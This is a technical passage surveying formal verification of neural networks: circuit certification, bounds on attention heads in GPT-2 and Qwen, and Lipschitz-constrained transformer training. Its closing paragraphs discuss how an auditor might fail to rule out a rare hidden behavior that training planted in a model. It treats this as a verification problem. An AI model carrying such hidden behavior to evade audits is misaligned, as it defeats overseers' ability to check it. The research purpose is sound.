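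Some of the looseness comes from applying a matrix's largest gain to every direction, and the rest comes from multiplying worst cases together. Using the Frobenius norm loosens the bounds further, because it treats the combined gain of all directions as the gain of a single direction.

A more refined method, based on differences within each row of a matrix, lowered the bound to 5.67 but still required multiplying some of the matrices together. A version that avoids this multiplication, and whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, gave a bound of 97.

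All of this happened within one attention head. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. If they are right, doing the full calculation may be the only way to show that it doesn't.

### Circuits certified over continuous ranges

For small networks, automatic verifiers can sometimes do better than hand-built proofs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used one to check circuits in image networks. Their circuits are sets of neurons or image filters that should reproduce the full network's output when everything outside the circuit has a fixed value.

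They join two copies of the network into one larger network. One copy is complete, while the other keeps only the circuit and holds the remaining components at constant values. The verifier tries to prove that the two sets of logits differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every image in a continuous region around the original. Because both copies receive the same image, the verifier can bound their difference on each image instead of comparing the worst output of one with the worst output of the other.

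In a second version, the two copies receive different images. The circuit runs on a fixed image, and the components outside it take the values they have when the full network runs on another image. The verifier checks the tolerance for every second image within a region, which covers a continuous range of replacement activations, while an ordinary test would try only a few.

The test networks came from the standard benchmarks of the verification field, which are far smaller than language models. Hadad and colleagues compared circuits found by testing sampled images with circuits found by verifying every step of the search:

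| Images | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Average components, sampled and verified | Average time, sampled and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway views) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

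All verified circuits held over the whole region by construction. They needed only one to three more components on average, so a strong guarantee didn't require keeping most of the network. In the second version, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with fixed replacement values held over the whole range of replacements, and the verified search took 3 to 90 minutes.

Most circuits that passed on sampled images failed the stricter check, so sampling is weak evidence about untested inputs, even nearby ones. A useful guarantee was still possible, however. Someone could apply the same pairing to the replacement test, with one copy running on x and the other on x̂, if verifiers could handle the networks involved, but Hadad and colleagues say current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

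### Verifying attention in language models

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that attention is harder to verify than the layers of older networks because it multiplies two changing quantities, the query and the key, and then applies the softmax. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) showed that the multiplication is the source of the difficulty. If the query and the tokens can each vary within a box, finding the worst output of a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, a computer can find the exact worst case efficiently.

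This kind of hardness concerns the worst instances and doesn't rule out good bounds for a particular model. Ataei derived a bound on how much an error can change an attention head's output. The bound's excess over the true worst case shrinks with the square of the error, while the change in output shrinks only in proportion to the error, so the bound is almost exact for small errors. On every head of GPT-2 small, it was tighter than the bound from CROWN, a standard verification method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each bound covers only one head, and combining heads and layers raises the compounding problem again.

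In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention heads keep attending to the same token when all input embeddings change slightly. They examined two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had found to attend to previous copies of a repeated name. When each entry of an embedding could change by up to 0.0005, one head's most-attended token was provably stable on all 60 test prompts, and the other's on only one. When entries could change by up to 0.002, the proofs failed for both heads.

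Changing each of an embedding's 768 entries by 0.0005 produces a change of length only about 0.014, and dictionary residuals are usually far longer. For layers after the first, Zhang and colleagues also estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, so those certificates are not strict proofs. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. Sampling and a deliberate search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases. About half of all cases were therefore neither certified nor refuted. These might be stable, or the search might have missed a counterexample.

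Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, took a more direct approach and derived a formula for how a head's output o responds to a small change in the normalized activation at an earlier token j. In the notation used for attention above, the Jacobian is

aⱼV + aⱼ(vⱼ − o)gⱼᵀ,

where gⱼ is the gradient of the token's score sⱼ. These are the mixing and routing terms again. The routing term, on the right, matters more when token j's content vⱼ differs a lot from the head's current output. The largest gain is therefore at most

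aⱼ‖V‖ + aⱼ‖vⱼ − o‖‖gⱼ‖.

Khemais compared a slightly looser version of this limit with measured gains at 12 sites in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The limit was 12 to 111 times the largest measured gain, with a median of 71. The test may explain part of this gap because it tried only 24 random directions at each site. In 1,536 dimensions, the gain along a typical random direction can be as little as 1/39 of the largest gain.

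This limit is local, so a guarantee for untested inputs needs a limit that depends only on the weights. Khemais derived such a limit, but it was typically about 170,000 times the measured gain and reached 4.2 million times the measured gain at one site.

Khemais did not test the product of these limits across layers but expects it to be loose. If the limits for ten layers were each 71 times too high, their product would be too high by a factor of about 10¹⁸. Khemais also computed a limit on the curvature of the normalization and MLP together, which is the M of the earlier assumptions. In five small transformers, this limit was between 650 and 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling.

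*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds that existing guarantees for the largest language models apply to filters around the model, a distribution of prompts, or the sequence of actions an agent takes, rather than to the network's worst case.

### Training a transformer to have a small constant

If the constants of ordinary models are too large, developers could train models with small ones. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for transformers with up to 145 million parameters by limiting the largest gain of each weight matrix after every training step.

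They also had to change the architecture. Normalization had no suitable limit, so they removed it. They divided attention scores by a larger number to make attention less sensitive. In place of the usual addition x + block(x), they used a weighted average,

((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x),

where N is the number of layers. If the block can't lengthen an error, neither can this average, while ordinary addition could double the error at every layer.

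| Model trained on web text | Upper limit on L | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Tight limits on weights | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Looser limits | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Loosest limits, four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a limit of 10 predicts text much worse than the ordinary model, with a loss corresponding to a perplexity of about 156 compared with 27. The limit for the model that matches ordinary training is too large to usefully bound the effect of any error that a standard 32-bit format can represent.

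Small Lipschitz bounds reduce performance less on easier tasks. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales networks with Lipschitz guarantees to billions of parameters, so size alone isn't the obstacle. But these networks contain no attention, whose gain is hard to control. No language model yet combines competitive performance with a small proven bound.

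### What a loose bound says about the model

One could argue that these numbers reflect weak proofs rather than dangerous models, and there is a lot of evidence for this. Gross and colleagues' models were right 99.92% of the time even when a proof could certify almost nothing. Newhouse and colleagues' transformer has a bound of 10²⁶⁴, but its activations are small, and they conclude from this that it operates far from the worst case.

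Even bounds that are far too high can help compare two models if they are computed in the same way. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues got higher guarantees for models whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The one with the smaller bound stayed more accurate on images altered to fool it.

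But the reply doesn't help an auditor who has to rule something out. Ataei observes that without a guarantee on how loose a bound is, a weak certificate looks the same whether the model is fragile or the method is poor.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. One would assume that the unexplained parts of a model are unrelated to each other unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Their own figures allow a simple test of this idea. If the four noisy remainders A, B, C and D had random orientations relative to one another, the size of their product would be about

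‖ABCD‖_F ≈ ‖A‖_F ‖B‖_F ‖C‖_F ‖D‖_F / √(32³),

since each of the three multiplications runs over 32 dimensions. The four norms multiply to 1,932, so the estimate is 10.7. The true value is about 12. Without the assumption of random orientations, the same four numbers give only the upper limit of 1,932.

An estimate like this doesn't require multiplying the matrices, but it is slightly too low, so it isn't a bound. It can also fail badly when errors are related, as they were in Kůr and colleagues' image classifier.

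Typical-case estimates are therefore most useful for predicting average damage and detecting when a residual does more than unrelated noise would. They are much weaker evidence against a rare hidden behavior. If training has produced an unprobed feature that later layers use, the feature and those layers are not randomly oriented relative to each other, so the estimate would be wrong in the case the auditor is worried about.
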